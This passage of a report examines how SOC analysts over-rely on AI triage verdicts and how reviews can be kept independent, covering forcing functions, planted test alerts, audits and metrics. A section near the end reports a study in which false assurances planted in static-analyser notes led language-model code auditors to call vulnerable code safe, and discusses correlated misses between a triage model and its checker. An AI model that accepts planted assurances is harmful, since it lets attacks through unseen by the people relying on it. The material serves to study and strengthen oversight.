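Microsoft's trial is better evidence about level 1, because it randomly assigned analysts and included planted errors. No comparable trial seems to exist for levels 2 to 4, and none has compared one level with another.

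### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

The article probably doesn't apply to most SOC tools, because it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include safety components of critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's introductory recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity. A tool that also monitors employees' behaviour might be covered, because some systems for monitoring workers are on the high-risk list.

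Where the article does apply, awareness alone may not help much, because warnings made no clear difference to the drivers in the road experiments and only partly helped Skitka's students.

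## Keeping human review independent and measuring it

Because warnings alone do little, a SOC needs procedures that get analysts to form their own judgment, and a way to check whether they do. The best-studied procedure is to have analysts judge an alert before they see the AI's verdict. In most experiments this makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it takes time and can also make them less likely to use correct advice. To measure reliance, a SOC has to plant cases with known answers, because naturally occurring errors are too rare to count. Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, online workers, airport screeners and radiologists, not SOC analysts.

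### Judging before seeing the verdict

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick decision and make people think about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 online workers. Each worker saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements with explanations, but in a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. The three forcing designs were:

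- workers chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer
- workers waited 30 seconds for the suggestion
- workers saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

Other workers saw the suggestion immediately or had no AI. The table covers only the meals that the AI got wrong.

| | Removed the AI's wrong choice | Removed the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
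| Forcing designs | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | not applicable | 49% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people using them still did much worse on meals the AI got wrong than people without an AI. The designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that judging before seeing the AI's answer is better than simply waiting for it.

Across all the meals, forcing made almost no difference (57% right, compared with 56%). These averages imply that when the AI was right, people with a forcing design chose correctly about 67% of the time and the others about 72%. That small loss, if real, could outweigh the gain in a queue where nearly every AI verdict is right.

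Workers found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted the system more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a SOC that chooses the interface its analysts say they prefer may increase over-reliance.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing interventions did not reduce the AI's influence. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can add mental load and worsen performance. It also appears to cite Buçinca's experiment as showing that people rely less on an AI when they have to consider why it might be wrong, but none of the designs reported in that experiment required participants to do this.

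*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested whether professionals decide differently when they make their own judgment before seeing an AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists employed by Mars checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight made a provisional diagnosis first. Mars was considering both workflows. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who saw its output from the start agreed 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made a provisional diagnosis first.

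Radiologists who judged first seemed to do better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right. On findings where radiologists seldom disagree, those who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, those who judged first were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others. These differences are uncertain because there were so few radiologists.

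The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and they kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where it differed from the AI's. If analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial had kept their own answers as often, they would have performed much like the control group, missing about 17% of the disguised attacks instead of 46% but flagging about 35% of the harmless emails instead of 14%.

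In a SOC, judging first means doing most of the investigation without the agent, which took 9 to 18 minutes per ticket in the university SOC. The SOC could save time by showing analysts the logs that the agent collected but hiding its verdict and rationale until they have recorded a judgment. Analysts would still depend on the agent's choice of logs, and no one seems to have tested this approach on them. The SOC would also have to hide indirect clues to the verdict, such as a queue named "AI-benign".

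### Requiring one piece of raw evidence

A SOC could require analysts to cite one log line, header or query result before they close an alert. This should make them open the evidence, and it might add only a minute per alert. No experiment appears to have tested the rule on people, but a required field is harder to ignore than the instructions to verify used in Skitka's research.

The rule could easily become a formality, because an analyst closing the invoice email could just cite its passed authentication check. The SOC should therefore ask for evidence that would probably look different in an attack, and reject text copied from the AI's report.

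### A second reader who hasn't seen the answers

In a blind second review, another analyst judges the same alert without seeing the AI's verdict or the first analyst's decision. Thurner and colleagues found that practitioners already know the "four-eyes principle", under which at least two people must approve something before it takes effect. One practitioner described using it for playbooks, the SOC's written procedures. But a colleague who reads the first analyst's conclusion before approving it isn't doing a blind review, and may accept that conclusion without checking it, as the first analyst may have done with the AI's verdict.

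Skitka's two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone, but they shared a screen and saw the same instructions. Studies of separate readers have produced conflicting results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher made people less likely to miss rare targets and another in which it didn't.

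Microsoft's trial suggests a best case for blind review. If one analyst saw a false-benign verdict, another didn't, and their errors were independent, both would miss about 8% of these attacks (0.46 × 0.17). The true figure would be higher because an email that fools one analyst is more likely to fool the other.

If either reader can escalate an alert, false alarms increase too. At the trial's rates, at least one of the two would flag about 44% of the harmless emails, compared with 14% for the analyst with verdicts alone. A second reading of every benign verdict in the example queue would take another 790 hours. Blind review therefore makes more sense for a small sample, or for alerts about critical machines.

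### Practice with wrong verdicts, and shorter queues

Training could include alerts with wrong AI verdicts, then explain which evidence should have led analysts to overturn them. The evidence for this approach is indirect and mixed. Teaching people about automation errors only partly helped the students in Skitka's study, and in Li and colleagues' study, practice with an overconfident AI led participants to reject more advice, both right and wrong.

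Practice sessions should include plenty of correct AI verdicts. If half the verdicts in training are wrong, analysts may learn to expect that rate in the real queue. Training may also wear off, while a forcing function acts when the analyst decides. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis in which steps taken during diagnosis improved accuracy more than teaching people about bias.

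According to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, the EU lets airport screeners inspect X-rays for only 20 minutes at a time, although little is known about how their performance changes over time. A SOC that applied the same limit to its analysts' review sessions would be adopting a rule with weak support.

Limiting the number of alerts per analyst is better justified, because people check less when other work competes for their time. But someone else then has to review the remaining alerts, or the SOC has to leave them unreviewed, and neither limit makes attacks less rare.

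### How airports plant false threats

Seeding known cases into the work exposes reviewers to events they would otherwise rarely see. Many airports do this with threat image projection (TIP), in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that a message then tells screeners whether the threat was planted. If they don't respond in time, a message tells them that they missed it. After a hit, the screener inspects the bag again without the planted image, because it could still contain a real threat.

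Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied how many planted threat images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software aimed to plant one in 2.9% of bags. They assessed the reliability of the screeners' scores, which is the share of the variation that comes from real differences between people. Reliability ranges from 0, when the scores are pure chance, to 1, when chance plays no part.

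About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability grows when a test becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If a 100-image test has a reliability of *r* = 0.7, doubling it to 200 images raises the reliability to 0.82. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

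The test became less informative over the four years. Average scores rose and screeners bunched near the top, so by the last six months it took 189 images to reach 0.7. The screeners may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images.

The researchers compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of these items. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding an item, which would raise 79% to roughly 85%. But screeners detected more planted images than real items, so a 90% score on planted images doesn't mean a screener would catch 90% of real threats.

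Part of the reason may be that some planted images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images. Judging by their ratings, 34% of planted images had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for those placed in bags.

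### Whether seeded cases reduce misses

The airport data show that planted threats can measure detection, but not whether planting them improves detection, because every screener saw them. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets improve detection by having students search for a letter T among similar shapes. The T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and the students received no feedback on these displays. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T and were followed by feedback. In those blocks, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any more false alarms.

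The benefit was narrow. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the added displays contained the same letter, students got better at finding only that letter. In an eye-tracking experiment, overall detection rose from 68% to 76%, although students looked at no more items before giving up. They had started looking first at shapes that resembled the letter they saw most often in the added displays. A further experiment suggested that the improvement came from making targets seem more common, not from feedback alone.

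Seeded cases may help analysts find more of whatever the SOC plants. An analyst who often sees planted phishing emails might get better at catching phishing, but probably not at noticing the misuse of an administrator's account. Reviewing seeded cases also takes time that analysts could spend on other work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

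### Planting attacks in a SOC's queue

Realistic tests are harder to create in a SOC than at an airport, because a screener judges a single image while an analyst investigating a ticket like the SteamCleanup one looks in five places. If a planted alert names a machine that doesn't appear in the device records, the analyst will recognise the test at the second or third lookup. The SOC can either write consistent records into every system or have its red team carry out a harmless version of the attack on a real machine. The second option is closer to an airport's covert test but costs more.

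The planted attack also needs a false-benign verdict, because an attack that the AI correctly flags doesn't test whether analysts accept such verdicts. Reversing the label, as Bono did, is simple but produces cases that were easy for the AI. Attacks that the AI missed by itself would be better, and a SOC can collect them from past incidents and red-team exercises.

Planting cases at the airport's rate would add about 283 attacks to the 9,491 alerts that the AI labels benign in the example queue. At five minutes each, they would add only about 24 hours to the 790 needed to review the real alerts. But few SOCs have 283 realistic attacks to plant every ten days, and analysts would soon recognise repeats. Analysts might also escalate more harmless alerts once attacks seemed 300 times as common. The students made few such errors, but they were telling Ts from Ls, which is much easier than telling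 attacks from administrators' scripts.

A SOC also has to keep planted cases from causing harm. It should intercept them after the analyst decides, before anyone isolates a server or calls in an incident team. It should exclude them from the records that an AI learns from, or a system like the one at Sophos will learn from attacks that never happened. It should also keep analysts from assuming that an alert is harmless once they learn it wasn't planted. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may make that mistake when the software reports that a suspicious bag contains no planted image.

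### Why random audits aren't enough

An alternative is to reopen a random sample of closed alerts and look for missed attacks. Suppose a share *m* of closed alerts are attacks. The chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. If the audit finds no attacks, the highest plausible value of *m* is the one that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3 ÷ *n*.

| Closed alerts reopened, all harmless | Share that could still be attacks | Work at five minutes each |
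|---|---|---|
| 300 | up to 1% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | up to 0.1% | 250 hours |
| 30,000 | up to 0.01% | 2,500 hours |

A clean audit of 300 benign verdicts supports an upper limit of 1% on the share that are missed attacks. In the example queue, that limit would allow 95 missed attacks among the 9,491 benign verdicts, although the queue contains only ten attacks. Even if the AI caught none of the ten, an audit of 300 benign verdicts would come back clean about 73% of the time. The 1% limit also assumes that auditors recognise every attack they reopen. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 2%.

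Seeded cases give a useful answer much sooner, because every one of them tests the analyst. Suppose analysts accept about 46% of the false-benign verdicts in 60 planted attacks. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 60) = 0.126

or about 13 percentage points, so the true acceptance rate is probably between 33% and 59%. Reviewing the 60 cases takes about five hours. The margin would be wider if the SOC reused a few attacks many times, since one unusually convincing case could then distort the result.

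A random audit estimates how many closed alerts are attacks, while seeded cases estimate the share of wrong verdicts that analysts accept. Seeded cases can't show how often the AI produces wrong verdicts in normal work, and they contain only the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. Random audits are still worth doing because they can reveal a common mistake that nobody expected, such as an agent misreading every log from one product.

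### A second model as checker

Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that they envisioned using one language model to verify another's output. The verifying model could read every closed alert without getting tired. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, the design in which agents challenged each other's decisions missed far fewer attacks than the other designs. But models can also follow wrong evidence, much as people do.

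Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on software code. They asked language models whether C and C++ functions contained a vulnerability, and gave the models notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check was present, and some were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits. The table shows the results for one configuration, deepseek-chat.

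| False note | Right verdicts with true notes | Right verdicts with the false note | Answers that disputed the false note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance about vulnerable code | 75% | 64% | 28% |
| Alarm about fixed code | 67% | 79% | 80% |

After a false alarm, the model looked at the line in question and usually found the check that the note described as missing, but a false assurance gave it no reason to look. Still, when asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms.

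Liu and Gao then repeated the main comparison on seven new models, with a hypothesis fixed in advance. On average, false assurances again moved verdicts towards "safe" more than false alarms moved them towards "vulnerable". The size of the effect varied by model, and one model that called nearly all the code vulnerable barely responded to either kind of note.

Adding instructions to the prompt didn't reliably help. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy under false assurances by 18 points at first, but by only 7 points on new code, a gain that could have been chance. It worked better to check every claim in a separate request and then show the model the refuted ones. On 300 new pairs of functions, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model, qwen-plus, improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain wasn't statistically significant.

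A benign verdict on an alert is also an assurance, so a checker that reads the triage agent's report may accept the verdict for the same reason. This is an inference, because Liu and Gao tested code rather than alerts and wrote the false notes themselves. It suggests that a SOC should have the checker compare each claim with the raw logs and show the analyst any claim that the logs contradict. The checker also needs to run its own searches to find evidence that the triage agent never retrieved.

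Even a good checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the triage model. Suppose each misses a share *m* of attacks and their misses have a correlation of ρ. Then

share of attacks that both miss = *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Triage model's misses that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The errors of two models in one SOC are likely to be somewhat correlated, because models learn from much of the same text and both may lack the same log or local knowledge. There seems to be no published measurement of this correlation for models that triage alerts. Using a different vendor's model might lower it, but won't help if the log needed to judge the alert doesn't exist.

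The checker also raises false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 5% of harmless alerts, it would return about 475 of the example queue's benign verdicts to analysts, along with at most one attack. Reviewing them would take about 40 hours, much less than reading all 9,491, but the analysts would again face a queue in which almost every alert is harmless.

### What to measure

The most direct measures of reliance are how often analysts accept wrong AI verdicts and how often they reject right ones. A SOC can calculate both rates from seeded cases, separately for benign and malicious verdicts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 46% to 30% in how often analysts accept false-benign verdicts, a SOC would need about 140 seeded cases with such verdicts before the change and another 140 after it. Results for individual analysts will be much less precise than the team's.

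Recording which evidence each analyst opened before closing an alert helps explain the errors. Suppose analysts accept 28 of 60 planted false-benign verdicts, and in 20 of those cases they never opened the log that showed the attack. The SOC should then make that log easier to reach or give analysts more time. If they had opened the log in most of the 28 cases, they would need help interpreting it. The record works best if analysts aren't judged on it, because anyone can open a log without reading it.

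A SOC can also measure the AI's influence without knowing which of its verdicts are right. It could hide the AI's verdict on a random 5% of alerts and compare how often analysts close those alerts with how often they close the rest. A large difference shows that the verdicts affect analysts' decisions, but not whether those decisions improve.

Agreement with the AI and closing speed are easier to collect, but both can improve while review gets worse. On the example queue's benign verdicts, a perfect analyst agrees with the AI 9,490 times, and an analyst who never looks at the evidence agrees 9,491 times. If average closing time falls from five minutes to two, the agent may be presenting the right log more clearly, or analysts may have stopped opening it. Rewarding speed makes the second explanation more likely, and a dashboard that shows only speed and agreement would show the change as an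 improvement.
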